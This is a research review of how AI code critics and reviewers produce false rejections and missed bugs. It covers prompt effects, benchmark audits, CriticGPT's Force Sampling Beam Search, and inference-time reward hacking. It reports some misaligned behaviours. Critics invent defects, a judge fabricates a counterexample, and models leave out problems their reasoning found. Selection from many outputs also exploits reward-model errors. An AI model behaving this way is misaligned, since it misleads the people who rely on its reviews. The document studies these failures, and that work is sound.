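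In another experiment, they simulated radon levels that depended on uranium and on the floor where the radon was measured, then gave the critic a model that ignored the floor. Five of the critic's twenty criticisms passed a threshold of 1%. Four identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth correctly noted that the model got the range of radon levels wrong but didn't identify the cause. When an ordinary language-model critic wrote the criticisms instead, the model that revised the program often added every available variable, including two irrelevant ones.

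The tests guard against false positives much better than against nitpicks, because even a trivial mismatch can be statistically significant with enough data. Li and colleagues relaxed the threshold to 15% when using the criticisms to improve real scientific models, since weaker evidence can still lead to a useful revision.

Most critiques cannot go through this procedure, because it needs a model that can simulate data and a criticism that reduces to a number. Running the "/safedir" function on a suitable path would show whether it opens a forbidden file, but there is no set of simulated programs to show how often a correct program would draw the same objection. There may not even be a decisive test for a claim that a proof skips a step or that code is hard to maintain.

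A critic's stated confidence can't reliably replace a p-value. Among the language models that Kim and colleagues tested without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the fewest genuine references, but its confidence was among the worst predictors of whether it was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about three times as many genuine references, yet its confidence matched its accuracy most closely.

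## How the request and missing context lead critics to invent problems

The chance that an objection is real depends partly on how the request is worded and how much of the relevant material the critic can read. The calculations so far treat this chance as fixed for each critic.

### Asking for an explanation and a repair

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, suggested that a model that has to explain and repair faults starts to assume that they exist. They gave three models short Python programs from the standard collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a written requirement, and asked whether the program met it. They treated all the programs as correct. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the full prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation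 and a corrected program.

GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 22.0% when it also had to explain itself, and 11.0% with the full prompt. Most of the pattern that Jin and Chen describe as general comes from this one model. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 59.1% of the same programs with the shortest prompt and 53.0% with the full one, and on QuixBugs it accepted 72.5% with both.

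The full prompt puts the verdict first and requires an explanation and a repair only if the verdict is no. A model that answers in that order, without reasoning beforehand, rejects the program before explaining why, so a bad argument in the explanation can't have caused the rejection. The request itself must have shifted the verdict, and two of its three steps apply only to faulty code.

Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that don't ask for a repair. One asks the model to summarize what the program should do, then what it actually does, and compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the HumanEval programs, far more than when it was asked only for a verdict, so writing a longer answer does not by itself make a model harsher. But the test contained no buggy programs, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

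Their follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, pairs each correct program with a buggy one, so it can measure both false rejections, where the model faults correct code, and false acceptances, where it accepts buggy code. The table gives each model's false-rejection rate, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
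| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |

The full prompt raised the rate of false rejections for every model on every collection, by between 3.8 and 52 percentage points. Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect. Mistral rejected fewer correct programs when asked for an explanation, while for Llama the explanation caused the entire increase and adding the repair step slightly reduced it.

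The stricter verdicts caught more bugs, and false acceptances fell from 11.5% to 7.9% on average. But the additional correct programs rejected could far outnumber the additional bugs caught. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when asked for the verdict alone and almost none with the full prompt, but the full prompt also led it to reject 267 more correct programs.

Few of these rejections were nitpicks about speed or style, so a filter for trivial remarks would have removed very few of them. In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for false rejections, critics claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. They added a requirement in another 14.1%, claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "at most") in 13.2%, and misread the requirement in 11.7%.

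Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program while describing it as correct. This fits the idea that the request pushes the verdict toward "no" before the model has found anything wrong. In 88% of its 147 contradictions, Gemini did the opposite and accepted a program while describing defects in it.

### The same prompts with newer models

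In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models. The repeat used Jin and Chen's programs and prompts, plus Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. Before the main run, Farrag set five percentage points as the smallest rise in false rejections that would justify switching prompts.

An audit of the programs found that the benchmark's MBPP tests never checked a program's output against the expected answer. Each test put the three assertions that make this check inside a function that was never called, so any program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, every buggy program failed, and so did 26 of the 533 entries labeled correct.

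The 533 MBPP entries also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so one wrong label could count against a model about six times. Of the 528 distinct buggy programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt had told the models to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to an apparently correct program. If a model ignored the indentation as instructed and accepted one of these, its answer was scored as a false acceptance.

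Farrag dropped repeats and programs with doubtful labels, which left 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. The false-rejection rate was 10.6% when models gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they added an explanation and 16.0% with the full prompt. In paired comparisons of each model's verdicts on the same program, the full prompt raised the rate by an average of 5.4 points over the verdict alone (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7), so the true effect could be above or below the five-point threshold. The rate rose for all six models, by between 2.6 points for GPT-6 Luna and 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash. The false-acceptance rate barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

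Many of the remaining "false" rejections turned out to be right. With the full prompt, at least one model had rejected 135 of the 424 supposedly correct programs. Farrag looked for inputs that would break them and concluded that 77 were defective. In another 29 cases the requirement was ambiguous. Only 23 programs showed no defect in the search. One MBPP task, for example, asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the "correct" program returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Other faults were more obscure, and 22 of the 39 defective programs that this search newly exposed failed only at numeric limits, for instance when a value grew too large for its type.

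With the labels corrected, false rejections rose from 3.7% to 5.9%, a paired increase of 2.2 points (interval 1.1 to 3.2), which is below the threshold. If programs that fail only at numeric limits still count as correct, the increase is 3.7 points. The corrected rates are probably a little low because Farrag searched the rejected programs most thoroughly for faults, so the "correct" group may still include faulty programs that every model accepted.

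| Models and labels | Verdict only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The top two rows use the same programs and the same scoring, so bad labels can't explain the gap between them. Better models probably account for much of it, but the sampling settings and system prompts also changed. The effect of the request has hardly changed in proportion. On the original labels, the full prompt multiplied false rejections by 1.45 in the old study and 1.37 in the new one.

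Stronger models seem less susceptible, though the evidence comes from only two pairs of models. Farrag also tested Claude Opus 5.5, whose false rejections rose by 1.9 points with the full prompt, compared with 7.8 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The rise was 2.1 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

So the direction of Jin and Chen's finding holds up, but its size is largely due to older models and a faulty benchmark. Their explanation remains a hypothesis. Farrag mentions a possible mechanism: assistants tend to agree with the premise of a request, and a request to fix something presumes that it is broken. (The loop in CR-Bench makes that premise explicit by telling the model that it has likely missed important bugs.) Neither study separates the effect of this premise from other effects of the longer prompt. One way to test it would be to request a repair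 but add that most of the programs are correct.

### What the explanation and repair are worth

When a critic rejects code without explaining why, the programmer has to find the fault. Claude Haiku explained its rejection of a QuixBugs function that is supposed to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly calling itself with smaller ones. Starting from 35 and 21, the function calls itself with 14 and 21, and then repeats that call forever. The model's repair made the remainder the second argument, and the repaired function returned 7, the correct answer. A programmer can check both the fault and the repair in a minute.

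With the full prompt, the six models correctly rejected buggy programs 3,643 times. Of their repairs, 93.1% passed the task's tests and 85.1% passed the strictest tests. Other language models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug.

Using the corrected labels, Farrag works out the results for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. Each prompt catches about 9.9 of the buggy programs. The full prompt wrongly rejects 5.3 correct programs, compared with 3.3 for the verdict-only prompt, but it also supplies about 9.2 repairs that pass the tests. Roughly 35% of the full prompt's rejections would be wrong, and about 25% of the verdict-only prompt's. If 30 of the 100 programs were buggy, 12% of the full prompt's rejections would be wrong.

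An automated pipeline that reads only the verdict gains almost nothing from the longer answer and gets more false alarms. For a person who would otherwise have to locate each bug, the longer answer seems worth two extra false alarms, although nobody has measured whether it saves time. Applying the repairs automatically is riskier. When the models rejected programs labeled correct, 17.5% of their repairs failed the tests or did not run. The share rose to 28.9% after Farrag removed the programs later shown to be defective.

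### Running the repair as evidence

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* introduces a "fix-guided" filter that uses a critic's proposed repair to check its objection. When the critic rejects a program and supplies a repair, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement.

If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the repair changed nothing that matters, so the filter turns the rejection into an acceptance. It does the same if the original passes and the repair fails, because the critic has broken working code. If the original fails and the repair passes, as with the greatest-common-divisor function, the rejection stands. If both fail, the critic is given the failed tests and up to two more attempts, and its first verdict stands if those don't resolve the case.

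Across Jin and Chen's five models, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. No model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the filter could use the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer of new code would not have. On MBPP, those assertions never ran, so they helped less than it seemed.

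Farrag reran the filter on the newer models' verdicts with the assertions working. It reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs, which lowered the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. In 39 of the 62 cases the repair behaved exactly like the original, and in the other 23 the repair failed where the original had not. The filter also accepted 11 buggy programs that the critics had correctly rejected.

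The filter reversed a third of the false rejections, far fewer than in the original study, but many of the others turned out to be justified. In 82 cases, the filter kept a rejection because the two versions gave different outputs on some input. Farrag checked these cases against the written requirements and found that they supported the repair's output in 57 cases and the original program's in 2. For programs not shown to be defective, the filter reversed 30 of 58 rejections.

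Access to hidden tests made little difference. When Farrag limited the filter to the examples printed in each requirement, false rejections after filtering were still about 8.6%. This is expected for MBPP, whose hidden and printed tests are identical, but the result also held for HumanEval, where nearly every task has additional hidden tests. Requirements with no examples, as in 14 of the 40 QuixBugs tasks, are a harder problem.

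Letting the critic run code is not a substitute for the filter. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to execute Python while it reviewed HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labeled correct, or 18.2%. Some of those 26 may have had real faults, because this comparison uses the labels from before the final correction. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own repair and ran only that. A working repair does not show that the original was broken, so the filter always runs both the original and the repair.

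Including test results in the prompt helped slightly at best. When the models could see the program's output on the examples printed in the requirement, false rejections fell by 1.5 points on the audited labels. On the corrected labels they fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Misread code, missing code and guessed intentions

Critics invent problems even when the request is neutral. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models, the best of them GPT-4-turbo, judge Java and Python functions written by people and by the models themselves. They then read 15 false rejections from each model. The most common cause, at 33%, was hallucination, in which the model criticized statements that did not appear in the function or complained that a requirement was missing when the function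 met it. In another 19%, the model had misunderstood what a statement did.

Some of these judgments depended on features of the code that don't affect its correctness. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they do, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

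Missing context caused a smaller share of the false rejections. Some models objected to calls to code they could not see, even when that code was in the standard Java library. But when Crupi and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the functions that need no outside code, the models judged no better. Context matters more in real pull requests, which have more surrounding code than a short benchmark function. Nearly half of the false positives that Zeng and colleagues read in SWR-Bench came from ignoring the surrounding code, and access to the whole repository can prevent some of those.

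Showing the critic more code would not help when the missing information is what the author wanted. Suppose a program must average a list of numbers, and the requirement doesn't cover empty lists. A critic may assume that the answer for an empty list should be zero, and object when the program raises an error instead. The added requirements in Jin and Chen's data are objections of this kind, and many of the rejections in Farrag's 29 ambiguous cases probably are too. Calling them false positives is a little harsh, because the author might have agreed with some of them.

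A critic can also make errors while tracing code step by step. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a model solves a task, another copy agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges who is right. One critic traced a correct program through an example but skipped the line that lowers a running count at the end of each pass. It concluded that the program returns −1 instead of 3. When the solver pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the trace without it.

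Traces like this accounted for 65% to 85% of the critics' false objections to code in the cases the team reviewed. A wrong trace looks like careful work, and a judge who does not run the program cannot easily tell it from a correct one. Elasky and colleagues think this is why false objections were more common for code than for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a critic must find the rule that turns one colored grid into another. In these puzzles, a made-up rule soon clashes with the worked examples. But they tested different models on the two kinds of task, which may account for some of the difference.

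Puzzle critics made mistakes too. One worked out the right rule and predicted a row of the grid identical to the solver's. It then misread a 6 in the solver's row as a 7 and objected that the row contained an illegal color. It maintained the objection even after the solver quoted the row back.

One of the judges' errors may have come from the wording of its instructions. The solver and the critic had correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, claiming that the program would overwrite the last item of a list whenever a certain variable was −1. The line just above the one it criticized rules that case out. The instructions had called for an independent counterexample, apparently as a safeguard against careless verdicts, but a correct program has none. Elasky and colleagues suspect that this instruction encouraged the model to make one up.

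### When critics object too little

Other results show critics that are too lenient. The same debates provide error rates for both harshness and leniency. The table converts the published shares into separate rates for correct and incorrect answers.

| Critic | Task | Correct answers it objected to | Wrong answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 3% | 51% |
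| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 16% | 37% |

The rates of false objections to correct puzzle answers are rough because they are based on counts of one and two. Still, every critic was much more likely to miss a real fault than to invent one. Critics usually missed faults because they adopted the solver's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that framing instead of the task.

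The request probably contributed here too. In the code debates, the critic's instructions allowed it to agree, ruled out arguments about efficiency, and warned that it would lose if it disagreed with a correct solution. Jin and Chen's full prompt contains no such warning. But Elasky and colleagues did not test the critics with a harsher prompt, and these critics were also judging answers from a copy of the same model.

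The same model can be lenient on one set of programs and harsh on another. Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the same prompt for Java and Python functions, changing only the name of the language. The model accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

Models are least likely to object when the task is not criticism. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eleven models requests for recommendations, some of which rested on a faulty premise. For example, a reader might ask for a book with print larger than 12 points when the catalog has no information about print size. The instructions did not mention looking for faults. Across 400 pairs of sound and faulty requests, the models wrongly objected in about 24 of 4,400 responses to sound requests (0.55%) and identified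 the problem in 49.45% of responses to faulty ones.

This fits the idea that the request sets the balance between false alarms and missed faults, but the evidence is indirect. Recommending a book is very different from reviewing code, and Chen and colleagues did not test requiring the models to look for problems. They had also screened the sound requests to make sure the models could answer them, which left little to object to.

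The models did worst on requests that left something out. In one, a shopper asks which of two weight benches can hold "my weight and the plates I'm using" but never gives a number. Across the benchmark, the models caught only 10.0% of such requests. They guessed the missing information and answered. A critic that invents requirements for code also guesses at what an unclear request left out, but it then objects to the code based on that guess.

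Models sometimes left a problem out of the final answer even though their reasoning had identified it. Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning of seven of the models. When that reasoning identified a faulty premise, the final answer did not mention it 26.9% of the time. For requests with missing information, the figure was 73%.

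## Force Sampling Beam Search: choosing a critique by score and number of highlights

McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust the balance between missed bugs and spurious objections without retraining their critic. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), has CriticGPT write 28 critiques of the same code, some short and some long, and picks the one with the highest total of the reward model's score plus a bonus for each highlight. A larger bonus therefore selects a longer critique. How well this works depends on the reward model, and therefore on the rankings used to train it.

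### Training on planted bugs

A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. The contractor then described the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. To get bugs that were hard to find, the researchers let contractors run a critic on the edited code and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The critic was ChatGPT for many of the bugs and an early version of CriticGPT for many others.

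Next, the contractor ranked four critiques of the edited code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The instructions were to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. The reward model was trained on these rankings and then used to train the critic.

Planting bugs made the ranking easier, because a contractor who has just planted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention. A contractor reading a critique of unfamiliar code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, and may not notice that the critique missed a serious bug. Many ordinary answers also have no severe bug, so a critic learns little from critiques of them. Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both planted bugs and ChatGPT's own mistakes, at least in automated tests with GPT-4 in place of human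 raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters' disagreements about unmodified code produced a worse reward model.

The planted bug doesn't help in judging a critique's other objections, though. Raters agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught the planted bug, so the reward model probably learned to recognize correct objections more reliably than false ones in the same critique.

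Reinforcement learning made the critic more conservative. Without search, CriticGPT's critiques had much higher precision than ChatGPT's but lower recall, and they could be less comprehensive on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The recall was lower partly because ChatGPT had had more training overall, not just because of CriticGPT's new training data. When the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT for an amount closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT beat it on both precision and recall.

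CriticGPT also learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted. The contractors' own descriptions covered only the planted bugs, and contractors usually rated these descriptions higher than independent raters did. A reward model trained on those rankings could have learned to favor short critiques that make a single point, although nobody tested this.

### Building 28 critiques

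The search takes advantage of CriticGPT's format, in which each objection begins with a highlight. If a program adds the characters that open a quotation to the end of an unfinished critique, the model continues by choosing a passage to quote and then commenting on it. The search goes as follows:

1. Open a highlight and let the critic write until it stops. Do this four times to get four critiques.
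2. Score the new critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending from each of these two. This means the hidden marker that ends the text, plus the last paragraph if it contains no highlight.
4. Open another highlight at the end of both critiques, and sample four continuations of each.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been four rounds of sampling.
6. Choose one critique from all those written in any round.

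In the "/safedir" example, the critique ended with a statement that all the issues must be addressed. Step 3 would delete that sentence, and the next forced highlight would make the critic object to something else in the function.

The first round has one starting point and produces four critiques. Each of the other three rounds has two starting points and produces eight, so the total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. With n continuations from each starting point, k critiques kept and d rounds, the general formula is

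n × [k × (d − 1) + 1]

which for n = 4, k = 2 and d = 4 gives 4 × 7 = 28.

A critique outside the top two in its round gets no continuations but remains a candidate for the final choice. A short critique from the first round can therefore be chosen over all later ones. One round can also add several highlights, since the critic may write more objections after the forced one.

A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, would have CriticGPT write 28 critiques and take the one with the highest score. But reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT concise, so most of those critiques would probably be short. Forcing highlights produces longer critiques, and each extends one that the reward model has already scored well.

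The search cannot return a critique that simply reports no problems, because all 28 critiques contain at least one highlight. If the code is sound, the critic has to raise a spurious objection or break its format by quoting a passage and approving it. This drawback would hardly show in the main evaluations, because the code in them had known bugs.

The researchers left the search out when they used CriticGPT to check ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewing the case agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT was useful for finding bad answers, but about three-quarters of its reports did not reveal a problem that serious. Forcing it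 to object to every answer would probably have pushed the 24% figure lower.

### Choosing one of them

From the 28 critiques, the search picks the one with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

where rm_score is the reward model's score for the whole critique and num_highlights is the number of passages it quotes. The modifier is a number that the operator chooses. McAleese and colleagues call it a length penalty at one point, but a positive value rewards length. They do not give the values they used. The setting that produced their shortest critiques could have been negative, which would make it a real penalty.

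Suppose the search produces critiques with two, three, four and five highlights, and the reward model scores them 1.9, 1.8, 1.5 and 0.9 respectively. The table shows each critique's total for four values of the modifier, with the highest total for each value in bold. The numbers are invented.

| Highlights | Reward score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.15 | Total, modifier 0.35 | Total, modifier 0.7 |
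|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | **1.90** | 2.20 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.80 | **2.25** | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.10 | **2.90** | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 2.65 | **4.40** |

The modifier sets how much reward score the operator will give up for one more highlight. Going from two highlights to three lowers the score by 0.1, so the search picks the longer critique once the modifier is above 0.1. The fourth highlight lowers the score by a further 0.3, and the fifth by a further 0.6.

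A high modifier can make the search choose a critique that the reward model scores much lower than another. If the model's scores follow the formula for paired comparisons, a rater has only a 27% chance of preferring a critique that scores 0.9 to one that scores 1.9. With a modifier of 0.7, the search still picks the lower-scoring critique because it has more highlights. That may be reasonable for someone who would rather read a few false alarms than miss a bug.

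Some lengths may be impossible to select. If the critique with four highlights scored 1.3 instead of 1.5, it would not be selected at any modifier, because it would need a modifier above 0.5 to beat the critique with three highlights, but the one with five would beat it at anything above 0.4. An operator raising the modifier would see the selected critique go from three highlights to five.

In steps 2 to 5, the search keeps critiques by reward score alone, without using the modifier. The same 28 critiques and scores can therefore be used for every modifier setting, and changing the balance only requires ranking them again. But with a high modifier, the search can still select only from the long critiques that the earlier rounds happened to produce.

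### What the search achieved

McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers for each model, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of length among the critiques written during the search.

| Percentile of length | CriticGPT, average highlights | ChatGPT, average highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2 | 4 |
| 25th | 3 | 5 |
| 50th | 4 | 6 |
| 75th | 5 | 7 |

Contractors rated the resulting critiques on code containing bugs that ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had caught. Their ratings for comprehensiveness and spurious claims form a trade-off curve. Within the range of the search, catching more of the serious problems meant including more nitpicks and false positives.

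However, the search also made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive and helped it catch planted bugs, so it did more than move CriticGPT along a fixed trade-off curve. McAleese and colleagues describe the results as longer critiques with "a reduced rate of hallucinations or nitpicks". Given the trade-off curve, this presumably means a lower rate than in ChatGPT's critiques, not than in CriticGPT's own shorter ones.

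ChatGPT gained less than CriticGPT from the same search with the same reward model. Its critiques became more comprehensive, but no setting gave them high precision. Even at the setting that produced its shortest critiques, ChatGPT averaged four highlights, as many as CriticGPT's standard version. The search can only choose among the critiques a model writes, so it cannot find a short, precise one if the model rarely writes one. ChatGPT had received more training overall, so its weaker result is evidence that the training on critiques mattered.

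There is also some evidence that critiques with higher reward scores contain fewer false alarms. When the researchers prioritized tasks where CriticGPT's critique had a high score, they were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones. This supports using the score to choose a critique, although the evidence compares critiques across different tasks, while the search compares critiques of the same code.

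The researchers don't know which setting is best for CriticGPT's intended job, helping people rate ChatGPT's answers. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of ratings and training a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better ratings and so to better models. They also noted that critics could introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

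One of their experiments gives reason for caution about the first part of that assumption. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running any code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. One solution had passed the problem's tests and the other had failed. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help the contractors, mainly because the critic could not find the bugs. The critic was an early version without FSBS, so the experiment does not show whether searching for a longer critique would have helped.

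### What one score and a count leave out

Spurious objections remained common despite the search. One reason is that the reward model scores the whole critique, so a good objection can raise the score of a critique that also contains a spurious one.

The appendix to the CriticGPT paper contains a critique that probably mixes a real bug with a false one. The code under review had two Python functions, one to encrypt text and one to decrypt it. CriticGPT objected that the code ignored the authentication tag, a short value that reveals whether someone has altered the encrypted message. This is a real security fault, because the decryption function never checks for tampering. CriticGPT also objected that the code imported its encryption library as "Crypto" instead of the "preferred" name, "Cryptodome". McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they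 don't say which. It is more likely the objection to the name, since "Crypto" is the normal name for the library the critique mentions, and "Cryptodome" belongs to a separately installed version. A rater could still rank this critique highly for catching the missing check, which would reward the false claim too.

The search also cannot remove an objection once it is highlighted. Step 3 removes a closing paragraph only if it has no highlight, so a highlighted false objection in a critique that survives the first round stays in every critique that continues it. If both survivors of a later round come from the same first-round critique, every later critique contains that false objection. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques could delete objections, and they achieved a better balance than any setting of the search.

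The highlight bonus is even cruder than the reward score. The reward score may reflect severity, since raters could consider it when ranking critiques, but the bonus is the same for a serious fault and a nitpick. The bonus also counts quoted passages rather than claims, so two complaints about one passage add one bonus, while one complaint split between two passages adds two. With a modifier of 0.35, the split version ranks higher unless splitting lowers the reward score by at least 0.35.

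*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* avoids some of these problems by scoring a critique on how well its points match those in a human critique. A critique that repeats a point gets zero, so splitting one argument into several points would not raise its score. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, only finding that error counts as a correct match, however many smaller points the model adds. But this method requires a human critique of the same answers, while FSBS can review new code without one.

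### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Choosing the highest-scoring of many critiques favors those that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

If 28 critiques are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring critique is overrated on average by about two standard deviations of the error. If the critiques' real quality varies as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring critique is on average about 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical one and overrated by the same amount, so only half of its apparent advantage is real. FSBS critiques share much of their text, so their errors are not independent and the exact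 numbers would differ.

In this simple case, adding critiques always improves the expected result. But it can make the result worse if the reward model's errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They generated 60,000 responses to one request and treated a reward model's scores as the true quality for most of them, but reversed the relationship at the top, so that a higher score there meant a worse response. As they chose from larger samples, the true quality of the selected response rose and then fell. They also proved that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-N, true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger.

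One remedy is to hedge, for example by picking a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the top one. When the scores were misleading for only the top 5% of responses, well-tuned hedging with roughly 50 or more samples gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top response. The tuning requires some measurements of true quality, so people would have to check some of a critic's objections.

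In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found the same rise and fall with an unaltered reward model. A small Llama model answered school mathematics problems, and the reward model picked one answer to each. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

The reward model gave one of its highest scores to a long, step-by-step answer to a problem about laundry. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The answer correctly gave David 100 pounds but calculated Raymond's amount as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's. On a different problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

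A reward model that scores detail as if it were quality would be especially harmful in a search that already rewards length. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that looked unlike the model's typical ones. Accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. A similar penalty might not suit FSBS, because a critique with several forced highlights is atypical by design.

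These results mean that a larger search would not be a safe way to reduce spurious objections unless people checked the results. They don't show that CriticGPT's search went too far, because the mathematics answers are very different from critiques, and McAleese and colleagues used 28 critiques throughout, far fewer than 512. They don't report results for larger searches.

Because FSBS keeps only two critiques in each round, it can also drop a critique that has found one unusual bug before building on it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) presents a case in which beam search (any search that repeatedly extends a few of the best partial outputs) does much worse than sampling that favors higher-reward outputs, even though the scores guiding the search contain no estimation errors. Halfway through, the search has already rejected every output with a certain beginning. FSBS is less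 exposed to this problem because it scores finished critiques and considers all of them in the final selection.

### What came after FSBS

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it wrote that it was starting to integrate similar models into the process of collecting ratings for ChatGPT. In a December 2025 account of OpenAI's newer code reviewer, Maja Trębacz and other OpenAI researchers wrote that earlier research such as CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz, the first author, had proposed and implemented FSBS.

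Their reason is that CriticGPT was for simpler tasks. It read short pieces of code and could not look through a project's other files or run anything. They don't single out the search as a problem, but they say a practical reviewer must meet limits on response time, and FSBS has to write and score 28 critiques in four successive rounds. With the newer reviewer, developers adjust the balance through written instructions, where they can ask for only the most certain and critical issues or for as many findings as possible.

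FSBS does not seem to have become widely used. Later methods also generate several critiques, but they usually sample complete ones independently instead of forcing one critique to get longer. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes the most similar method, in which a critic comments on descriptions of videos. A reward model trained to judge critiques scores up to 16 of them, with no bonus for length, and the best one guides a single revision of the description. Choosing among parallel candidates by reward score worked better than revising repeatedly without that selection step.

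Critics of mathematical solutions often combine the verdicts of several critiques instead of choosing one critique. *DeepCritic* (2025) uses a majority vote over eight critiques, and *RefCritic* (2025) combines up to 64. Using 64 critiques improved RefCritic's judgments of solutions by 4% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, but the gain was smaller on a set of olympiad problems. A vote can prevent one mistaken critique from condemning a correct solution, but it produces only a verdict, not a list of objections, so it cannot replace FSBS for someone who needs to know what to fix.

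Code reviewers do need such a list, and the result depends on how the reviews are combined. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tests the simplest method, which keeps every finding that either of two models reports. It measures F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.365 alone and between 0.304 and 0.333 when paired with one of four other models. The models largely found the same bugs, so the second one added mostly false positives. The merging step that Zeng and colleagues tested can drop mistaken points, and it raised F1 whether the reviews came from one model or several.

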